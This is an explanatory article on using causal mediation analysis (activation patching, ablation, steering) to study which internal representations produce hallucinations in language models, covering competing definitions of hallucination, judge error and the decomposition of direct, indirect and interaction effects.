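# Causal mediation of hallucinations by internal representations in language models

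## How a language model produces text, and what a mediation question asks

A language model hallucinates when it states something false, or something that neither its source nor its training supports. Between the prompt and such a statement, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called internal representations. Research on causal mediation tries to find which of these carry the effect of the prompt to the false words. The method comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers use it to separate the routes by which a drug or a policy produces its result. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), and other groups have since used it to study false answers.

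Mediation is of practical interest largely because developers who want to prevent doubtful answers by changing the model need to know which internal states produce them. Any signal that correlates with such answers is enough if they only want to warn users.

### From prompt to word

The correct continuation of the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" is Naypyidaw, which replaced Yangon as the administrative capital in November 2005. Yangon's metropolitan area still has more than seven million people, compared with fewer than a million in Naypyidaw, and writers have had many more decades to call Yangon the capital. A model trained on their text may well answer Yangon. Models will differ, and the probabilities below are only illustrative.

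Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single name can take several: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. For token position $i$ and layer $l$,

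$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The running vector $h$ at one position is the residual stream. Any number or vector that the network computes on the way, including $h$, $a$ and $m$, is an activation.

If we expand the formula layer by layer, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, names this additive structure as one reason transformers are well suited to such research. A researcher can remove or replace one term of the sum without changing the terms already there, although every later layer will then compute from the altered sum.

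An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. How well the query matches each key determines that position's weight, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies the weighted average of the values by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. At the last word of the example, "called", a head might put most of its weight on "Myanmar" and copy the information about the country that lower layers have added there. The architecture masks out later positions, so the vectors at "Myanmar" can depend on "The capital of" but not on "is a city called".

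The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to its original length. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one residual stream, and an MLP can then combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues add that MLPs often retrieve facts. If so, MLPs at "Myanmar" would add associations with the country, perhaps including both cities, and attention heads in higher layers would carry one or both cities to the last position.

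After the final layer, the model scores the vector at the last position against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Suppose the first token of "Yangon" gets a probability of 0.6 and the first token of "Naypyidaw" gets 0.2. The software around the model picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process until the answer ends. Each run uses only the trained weights and the text so far. If "Yangon" was drawn, the model now processes it as input in the same way as the words the user typed.

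### Treatment, mediator and outcome

The usual everyday example of mediation comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. A drug for a disease gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, the aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. Some of the drug's effect on recovery passes through the aspirin. This part of the effect is indirect, and the rest is direct. A manufacturer hoping to remove the side effect would want to know how much the drug would still help if patients no longer took aspirin.

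Direct and indirect effects can work against each other. Pearl retells an older example about a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots, so the pill indirectly lowers that risk. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't shows only the net effect, which could be close to zero even when the direct and indirect effects are both strong.

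Researchers draw such situations as causal graphs. The nodes are variables, an arrow means that one variable influences another, and a mediator is any node on a path from cause to effect. An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its usual causes. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Nobody can do this in a clinic, because the only way to learn how much aspirin a patient takes on the drug is to give them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated.

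Vig and colleagues point out that neural networks don't have this difficulty, because a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under as many interventions as the study needs. In their example, the model was given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigned a probability of 22.4 percent to "she" and 3.1 percent to "he". When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4 percent for "she" and 31.5 percent for "he". Changing the word is the treatment, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the outcome. The mediator, like the aspirin, is a single neuron, meaning one number in an activation vector. The prompt influences the neuron, which in turn influences the prediction.

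Researchers don't have to guess the causal graph either, at least at the finest level. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the network's computation as the full causal graph, so every component between input and output is a possible mediator. The large number of candidates is a problem. If each word of the Myanmar prompt is one token, a model with 32 layers produces 256 residual-stream vectors for it, not counting attention heads, MLP outputs or neurons. Mueller and colleagues also list directions in activation space that combine many neurons, and researchers need an additional tool to find those directions.

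For the Myanmar prompt, a convenient outcome is the log-odds of the false answer against the true one. With the illustrative probabilities, this is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Any value above zero means the model gives Yangon a higher probability than the true answer. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure on very similar prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and takes the outputs of MLPs and attention heads as candidate mediators.

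The treatment is harder to choose, because an effect is always a difference from some baseline. Suppose the model answers Naypyidaw when the prompt contains a date, as in "Since 2006 the capital of Myanmar has been a city called". The dated prompt can then be the baseline and the undated one the treatment, and the mediator could be the residual stream at "Myanmar" after layer 15. The researcher runs the dated prompt but inserts the vector that the undated prompt produced at "Myanmar". If the log-odds move towards Yangon, that vector carries some of the effect of leaving out the date. If the baseline were "The capital of Thailand is a city called", the researcher would instead be measuring the effect of naming Myanmar rather than Thailand.

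It also matters where the two prompts differ. If the date came after the country, as in "The capital of Myanmar since 2006 is a city called", the vectors at "Myanmar" would be identical in both runs, because the vectors at a position don't depend on later positions. The vectors at "Myanmar" therefore could not mediate any of the difference between the two answers, even if they contributed a lot to each answer.

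### Reading a state and changing it

Some methods read a model's activations without changing them. For example, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from activations, such as whether the coming answer is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. Vig and colleagues also note that it is hard to distinguish what the model learned from what the probe learned in its own training.

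A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few parts from a large set. Each part is a feature, a direction in activation space. Researchers turned to these directions because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists one from the small model GPT-2 with the automatic label "names of locations or places, specifically focusing on the city of Yangon". It is active on roughly one token in 4,000. The tokens whose scores it raises most include "Yang", "Xiao" and "jiang", which look more like pieces of Chinese names than anything about Myanmar. The label may fairly describe the text that activates the feature, but it is a poor guide to how the feature affects an answer. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that also influence behaviour when someone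 manipulates them, so by their standard a sparse autoencoder supplies only candidate features.

Other methods change the activation and record how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run, as in the test with the dated prompt. Lincroft and colleagues show that reading a vector and patching it can give very different results. They took the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and read it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate vector. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they patched that vector into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's prediction changed from Rome to Paris.

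Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the preference for Yangon then disappears, the answer depended on that component, at least for this prompt. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation to change what the model writes, perhaps so that it admits it doesn't have an answer. If this works, the vector's direction can cause the behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusals. Researchers have found a direction that makes models refuse or comply, but other structures may also represent refusal.

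### Two meanings of the mediation of hallucination

"Mediation of hallucination" can refer to two questions, which call for different experiments. The first is whether an internal state carries the effect of the prompt to the false answer. Here the hallucination is the outcome, and the mediator is an activation that need not be false or about anything in particular. The patch at "Myanmar" and the work of Yu and colleagues both test claims of this kind.

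The other question is whether false content, once the model has formed or written it, carries the effect of earlier states to later text. Here the hallucination itself is the mediator. Suppose the model has answered "Yangon" and the user then asks where the country's parliament meets. The parliament is in Naypyidaw, but the model may well name Yangon again. The written answer may have caused the repetition, or the state behind the first mistake may have produced the second as well, and would have done so whatever the first answer had been.

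The architecture allows both routes. Attention heads at later positions can use the word "Yangon" as well as the vectors at the end of the original prompt, which are the same whichever token the software picked. A researcher can begin to separate these routes by replacing the written "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw", leaving everything before it unchanged, and asking about the parliament again. The random draw helps because the same state will sometimes produce one city and sometimes the other.

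*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question "What is the capital of Poland?" They did the same for 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong city. At least 80 percent of the time, with some variation between models, the answer was either the city in the prompt or the capital the model had learned in training. False words in the prompt can thus compete with a learned answer. But because the researchers wrote the false sentences, the experiment tests only how a written falsehood affects the later answer. A claim of mediation also needs evidence that an internal state led the model to write the falsehood. The answer "London" is also hard to classify, because it is false about Poland but faithful to the prompt.

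## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers who test general knowledge and researchers who test summarisation both use the word "hallucination", but for different failures. A model that repeats a prompt's false claim about the capital of Poland fails a test of general knowledge but not one of summarisation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered the paper's survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

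Mediation studies need a fixed definition of hallucination because it is usually their outcome variable. Two groups could patch the same activation in the same model and report different effects only because they label the answers differently.

### False, unfaithful or unsupported

Researchers first used "hallucination" in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Summarisation researchers then extended the term to any passage that the input document doesn't support, even if it is true. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither confirms nor refutes.

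Chatbots often answer without a source document, so many researchers now check the answers against facts about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They divide plausible texts into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. For hallucinations, $\mathcal{E}$ contains every plausible text with at least one plausible falsehood. "I don't know" belongs to $\mathcal{V}$. The model's error rate is the probability that it generates a text in $\mathcal{E}$. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

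*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats factual accuracy as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues don't call it a hallucination. They argue that facts about the world can be hard to establish and are sometimes controversial, whereas the training data give a standard internal to the model. Few outsiders can search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

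Theoretical work uses a stricter version. In the framework of Kalai and Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) presents it, a fact is any statement that can occur in the distribution of documents from which the training text is drawn. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct inference would count if no page contains it. Kalai and colleagues avoid a conflict between truth and support in the training data by assuming that the data contain no errors. Under that assumption, every false statement is also unsupported, so their lower bounds on false statements apply to unsupported statements too. Real training data do contain errors, so a model can make a false statement that its training data support.

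Liu and colleagues propose one template for all of these. An evaluator must specify a reference world $W$, which could be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard, and a policy $P$ for what to do when sources conflict. The evaluator must also specify a view, meaning the part of $W$ that the model can see. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then marks each claim $c$, made in response to input $x$, as true, false or unknown. With $C(y)$ for the set of claims in the output $y$,

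$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

In their example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is a hallucination if $W$ is the prompt, but not if $W$ is the real world.

The template requires researchers to state their assumptions, but it doesn't quite cover the older definitions. An extrinsic hallucination in a summary is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so the natural value of $T$ is "unknown", but the formula counts only "false" claims as hallucinations. A summarisation researcher would have to add a rule that unsupported claims are false. Liu and colleagues also concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and that whoever designs the test must still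 choose how to divide an answer into claims.

### Guesses, ignorance and errors despite knowledge

None of these definitions depends on how sure the model sounds. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, because "I'm not sure, but maybe Yangon" gives the reader a reason to check that a bare "Yangon" doesn't. They count a response as confident if it doesn't express uncertainty in words, even if the model assigns the answer a low probability. *HACK* (2025) instead classifies hallucinations by the model's own certainty in its response, and separately by whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

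Kim and colleagues also consider what the model knows, but they infer it from the model's responses. They retry a question the model got wrong with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If any of these produces the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, it is a "confabulation". If no response is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, they label the question "UNK" and don't count it as a hallucination.

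Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), earlier made a similar distinction with a much stricter test of knowledge. They call an error HK⁻ if the model lacks the answer and HK⁺ if it errs despite having it. For each question they collected six short answers, one by always taking the most probable token and five by random sampling. If the correct answer never appeared, they labelled the question HK⁻. If it appeared all six times, they assumed the model knew the answer and changed the prompt to see whether the model would get it wrong. They excluded questions that the model answered correctly one to five times.

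Three open models, tested on two sets of trivia questions, gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 percent of the questions they had earlier answered correctly all six times. The error rate was highest when the prompt began with three false question-and-answer pairs, but the models also made errors when the prompt only asked for factual and precise answers. Mistral-7B, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but now placed it in the Pacific. Some of these errors may come from the change in format, since the knowledge test gave the model three worked examples and the new prompt gave it one.

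The two tests of knowledge can give very different results for guesses. In their fullest set-up, Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, or 450 combinations. A model that picked a birthday at random each time would hit the right date at least once with probability $1-(364/365)^{450}$, or about 71 percent, and its error would then be misclassified as a semantic illusion. Real models repeat certain dates, so the actual risk is probably much lower. With the ten paraphrases and single setting that Kim and colleagues recommend for routine use, the probability for random guesses falls to about 3 percent. For yes-or-no questions, though, even ten random answers would almost always include a correct one. Simhi and colleagues require six correct answers out of six, which for birthdays could hardly be luck, but this excludes every question on which the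 model is only sometimes right.

The distinction between HK⁺ and HK⁻ errors matters for correcting them. Simhi and colleagues put an instruction to be entirely factual in front of prompts that had led to errors. This corrected between 9 and 51 percent of HK⁺ errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but at most 3.2 percent of HK⁻ errors. The gap is partly a result of how the questions were selected, because the model had already answered every HK⁺ question correctly under some prompt. It is still a reason to analyse the two groups separately in mediation studies, as Yu and colleagues do with their own division, based on which components fail. An activation might have a large effect when the answer is stored and none when it isn't, so an average over both groups would misrepresent its effect in each.

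### Confabulation and bullshit

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that in psychiatry a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. A language model that invents a birthday hasn't misperceived anything, so some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false accounts that patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, with no intention to deceive. Comparing the error to a failure of memory suits a system that answers from what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues object that the clinical term is narrower than its supporters suppose. Patients confabulate because a memory is missing or inaccessible, so the word fits errors that persist however a question is worded, but not errors that go away when it is reworded.

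*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that ChatGPT's false statements are neither hallucinations nor lies but "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard to whether it is true. On their account, programs like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and their designers built them to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact. The word "hallucination" suggests that the program misperceives something and then tries to report what it believes, and Times Higher Education quotes the philosophers as wanting to correct that impression. They also think the choice of metaphor influences policymakers and the public.

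Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing agents, whereas the model is a "non-agentive system". Frankfurt gives this objection some support when he writes, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to. It is hard to see how something without aims could try to do that. Hicks and colleagues can answer this objection because they distinguish a "soft" kind of bullshit that requires no intention to mislead.

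The term "bullshit" has a more practical drawback for causal research. Frankfurt allows that bullshit may be true, and the argument that models produce it because of how they were designed applies to every sentence they write. If a correct answer about Naypyidaw and an incorrect one about Yangon are equally bullshit, the label never varies, so there is no effect on it to divide into direct and indirect parts. Whether a network's activations distinguish true statements from false ones is also an empirical question that cannot be answered from the designers' purposes.

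### Five answers under four standards

The definitions agree about most ordinary errors. They come apart on the five answers below.

| Answer | False about the world? | Conflicts with, or goes beyond, a given source? | Unsupported by both training data and prompt? | Confident and incorrect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct birthday, guessed | No | No source | Yes | No |
| "Yangon", learned from old texts | Yes | No source | No | Yes |
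| The birth year of an invented violinist | False or unknown | No source | Yes | Yes, if the right reply is that no such person exists |
| "Two", when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark | Depends on the claims extracted | No | No, since the question supplies the premise | Depends on the reference answer |
| An accurate summary of a false article | Yes | No | No | Yes, if graded against the world |

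A model with no information about someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of naming the right day. The right date and the 364 wrong ones may come from the same internal state, with only random sampling deciding between them. If a hallucination is defined as a false output, the researcher then gives opposite labels to outputs with identical causes inside the network. Defining it as an output unsupported by the training data avoids this in principle, but the short-answer test in *HalluLens* compares each response with a reference answer, so it would mark the lucky guess correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* criticizes most scoreboards for rewarding such guesses in the same way.

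Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Texts from before Myanmar moved its capital to Naypyidaw correctly call Yangon the capital, so by this standard an intervention that changed "Yangon" to "Naypyidaw" would correct a factual error without removing a hallucination. Capital cities are also a slightly odd test bed because, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, language models rarely hallucinate about them, since every capital appears repeatedly in the training data. Their theory predicts errors on facts that appear only once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Capitals suit mediation experiments because the answers are short and easy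 to check, but the internal states behind a wrong capital may differ from those behind an invented birthday.

Bang and colleagues count any specific information about invented people or things as a hallucination. One of their test questions asks about a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues are more lenient in one worked case, where a model describes Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. They mark the claim that its capital is Freedstadt as false because, according to a retrieved document, it has no capital. But they mark the claim that it has two million inhabitants as unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. The violinist's birth year may or may not count as one, depending on whether the evaluator adds a rule about people who never existed.

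The question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" comes from psychology, and Kim and colleagues take the name "semantic illusion" from research on it. People readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. A model that gives the same answer has literally asserted only a number. Whether it has also asserted something about Moses depends on how the evaluator extracts claims. The answer would be correct on a benchmark whose reference answer is "two" and wrong on one that requires the model to object to the question. Under a strict standard of agreement with the input, the objection could itself count as a hallucination, because it contradicts the question.

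A sentence that repeats the false article is faithful to the source but false about the world, and the reverse can also happen. Bang and colleagues describe a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games were according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is true of the world but a hallucination relative to the document. On documents like this one, a patch that makes attention heads copy more from the prompt and rely less on learned facts would reduce hallucination measured against the source and increase hallucination measured against the world.

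### From a definition to a label

Experiments also differ in which questions they count. On the short-answer test in *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83 percent of the questions and answered 48 percent of the rest incorrectly. GPT-4o declined only 4 percent and answered 45 percent of the rest incorrectly. Bang and colleagues call the error rate among attempted questions the hallucination rate, and it is similar for the two models. But Llama answered only about 8 percent of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 43 percent for GPT-4o. An intervention that made a model decline its hardest questions would lower the hallucination rate even if it changed none of the remaining answers.

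An instruction can have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent of the questions that the model had initially got wrong, and the UNK category grew from 2 to 32 percent. The instruction had a large effect on confabulation but almost none on whether the model ever produced the right answer, because the two categories together went only from 38 to 36 percent. The labelling rule probably exaggerates the drop in confabulations, since one expression of uncertainty under any condition moves a question into UNK, even if the model still answers the original prompt falsely and without expressing doubt. Mediation studies intervene on single runs of the model, so they need a label for each response rather than each question.

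The easiest label to compute is the one Yu and colleagues use, the log-odds of a false first token against the true one. It requires neither a written answer nor a grader. Because log-odds vary continuously, they can register an effect too small to change which word the model writes. But they don't depend on how probable any other token is. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that Yangon's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.006 and Naypyidaw's from 0.2 to 0.002, with the rest spread over unrelated words. The log-odds are still about 1.1, so the researcher would conclude that the patch did nothing.

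String matching checks the text for the correct answer. In their knowledge test, Simhi and colleagues looked for an exact match within at most five tokens, and a name like "Colosseum" can take four. A model that begins "The answer is the Indian…" runs out of tokens before finishing the name. "Nay Pyi Taw", another spelling of Naypyidaw, the Burmese capital, would fail an exact match. A simple search for the name would pass "not Naypyidaw" as correct. So an intervention that changes the model's phrasing can change the score without changing what the model asserts.

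A second language model can judge answers more flexibly. Bang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found it 95.56 percent accurate at judging correctness and 96.67 percent accurate at recognising refusals. The reference answers were also machine-generated, and 97.2 percent of the sample they checked were correct. Answers that the judge labelled unverifiable counted as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes accept wrong but confident answers.

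When a question uses an invented name, there are no facts to check, so the researcher only has to record whether the model declines to answer. But this label measures willingness to answer, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Experiments on refusal therefore need real names too, to test whether an intervention also suppresses answers the model could have given correctly.

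### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose an intervention reduces the true hallucination rate from 60 to 30 percent. A judge catches 90 percent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 percent of correct answers. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of hallucinations that the judge catches and $f$ the share of correct answers it flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

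This gives a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62 before the intervention and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41 afterwards. The measured rate falls by 21 percentage points, although the true rate fell by 30.

As long as $s$ and $f$ stay constant, every measured difference between conditions is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, which is 0.7 here. The direction of the effect and the ranking of activations by effect size are therefore still correct. A researcher who knows $s$ and $f$ can recover the true rate from $p = (m-f)/(s-f)$, a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests. An overall accuracy like the one for the *HalluLens* judge isn't enough for this correction, because it doesn't separate missed hallucinations from false alarms.

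Interventions on activations can also change $s$ and $f$. Strong steering, for example, may make the text vague or incoherent. Suppose the true rate stays at 60 percent, but the false statements become so vague that the judge catches only half of them. The measured rate is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38, a fall of 24 points from 0.62. An intervention with no effect on hallucination would look better than the one that halved it. Correcting the result with the original error rates moves the estimate even further from the true rate, to about 26 percent.

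The error can also hide a real effect. Suppose the true rate again falls from 60 to 30 percent, but the intervention garbles the correct answers so that the judge flags half of them. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62, the same as before the intervention. A judge that counts unverifiable answers as hallucinations would be prone to this mistake.

The intervention has affected the label through the text's style rather than its truth. Automatic detectors are also sensitive to style. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors and found that their average score was highest for questions in the UNK category, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. The detectors varied a great deal, so this order may not hold for any particular detector. But if a detector is used to measure the outcome, an intervention that makes a model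 hedge more could be counted as increasing hallucination.

To check for such changes, researchers can have people label a random sample of answers from every condition, without telling them which condition produced each answer, and estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each condition. Incoherent answers should have their own category, because otherwise a patch that only makes the model incoherent can be mistaken for one that acts on the cause of its false statements.

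## Direct, indirect and interaction effects inside a network

A researcher can patch an activation from the run with the false answer into the run with the true one, or the other way round. The two patches often have effects of different sizes, because an activation's effect may depend on the state of the rest of the network. Epidemiologists faced the same problem when studying drugs and their side effects, and language model researchers have adopted their definitions, sometimes under different names.

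### Four outcomes and the effects between them

Let $a$ be the condition that yields the false answer and $a'$ the condition that yields the true one. In the Myanmar example, $a$ is the undated prompt and $a'$ the dated prompt. The mediator $M$ is the residual stream at "Myanmar" after layer 15, and $M(a)$ is the vector that the undated prompt produces there. The outcome $Y$ is the log-odds of Yangon against Naypyidaw. $Y(a', M(a))$ is then the outcome when the model runs the dated prompt but the researcher patches in the vector from the undated one. With invented numbers, the four combinations are:

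| | Vector from the undated prompt, $M(a)$ | Vector from the dated prompt, $M(a')$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undated prompt, $a$ | $Y(a) = 3$ | $Y(a, M(a')) = 1$ |
| Dated prompt, $a'$ | $Y(a', M(a)) = 0.5$ | $Y(a') = -1$ |

At log-odds of 3, Yangon is about 20 times as probable as Naypyidaw. At −1, Naypyidaw is about 2.7 times as probable as Yangon. The effects are differences between these outcomes:

$$\begin{aligned}
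\text{total effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a') = 4\\
\text{pure indirect effect} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = 1.5\\
\text{pure direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') = 2\\
\text{interaction} &= Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 0.5\\
\text{total indirect effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = 2
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect includes every route that avoids $M$. For example, attention heads at the last word can read the date from the date's own position without going through "Myanmar". The pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to 3.5. The remaining 0.5 of the total effect appears only when the mediator and the other routes change together, and the total indirect effect includes it. A researcher could therefore correctly report that this vector carries either 37.5 percent of the total effect, using the pure indirect effect, or 50 percent, using the total indirect effect.

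The two patches also differ in whether they change the answer. Inserting $M(a)$ into the dated run moves the log-odds from −1 to 0.5, so Yangon becomes the more likely answer. Inserting $M(a')$ into the undated run moves them further, from 3 to 1, but Yangon remains the more likely answer. If the researcher counted only changed answers, it would seem that the vector can cause the error but that correcting the vector has no effect.

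### One name for two quantities

Pearl credits the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with a 1992 analysis of direct effects that also worked for nonlinear systems. His own later paper added a definition of the indirect effect, which he called "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have had under the treatment, rather than one the experimenter chose. His formula is the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" in the same way.

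The labels "pure" and "total" distinguish two quantities that are both called indirect effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural indirect effect" for $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which is the total indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect as the change in a normal run of the model when a researcher alters the mediator. That can be either quantity, depending on which prompt counts as the normal run. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect and an interaction.

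A theorem in Pearl's paper relates the two quantities. Suppose the researcher calls the undated prompt the baseline and the dated prompt the treatment. The pure indirect effect is now $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a) = -2$, which is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed. Two teams could run identical patches on identical prompts and report pure indirect effects of 1.5 and −2 only because they chose different baselines.

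### What interaction can hide

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The paper points out that neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the total effect isn't. The opposite can happen when either of two routes is enough. The table below compares these cases with the worked example, keeping $Y(a) = 3$ and $Y(a') = -1$ throughout.

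| | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both routes needed | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either route enough | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Redundancy of this kind is quite plausible in factual recall. Several MLPs might each add enough information about Yangon to produce the false answer. Replacing the output of any one MLP would then leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who measured only the total indirect effect would conclude that none of them contributed. If a head moves information that a later head depends on, the pure indirect effect can fail to detect the first head's contribution, because the later head may not use that information under the baseline prompt.

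Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that clinicians can learn something useful from interaction, which many statisticians have regarded as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly regard interaction in networks as informative.

Ablation requires one more distinction, because it sets the mediator to a value $m^*$ that neither prompt need produce, such as zero. VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, splits the total effect into four parts, two of which depend on such a reference value. The controlled direct effect is $Y(a, m^*) - Y(a', m^*)$, the effect of the prompt while the mediator stays at $m^*$. The rest of the pure direct effect is the reference interaction, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes as

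$$Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a')) - Y(a, m^*) + Y(a', m^*).$$

Suppose that setting the vector at "Myanmar" to zero gives log-odds of 0.8 with the undated prompt and −0.5 with the dated one. The controlled direct effect is the difference, 1.3, and the reference interaction is 0.7. Adding the other interaction of 0.5 and the pure indirect effect of 1.5 gives the total effect of 4. Using an average vector instead of zero would change the 1.3 and the 0.7, but their sum would still be 2.

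Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug has a pure direct effect of zero but can have a positive controlled direct effect. The patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero because aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, so the drug doesn't work. The controlled direct effect is positive if a doctor gives aspirin in both conditions, because the drug then works.

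### Why medicine needs assumptions that a network doesn't

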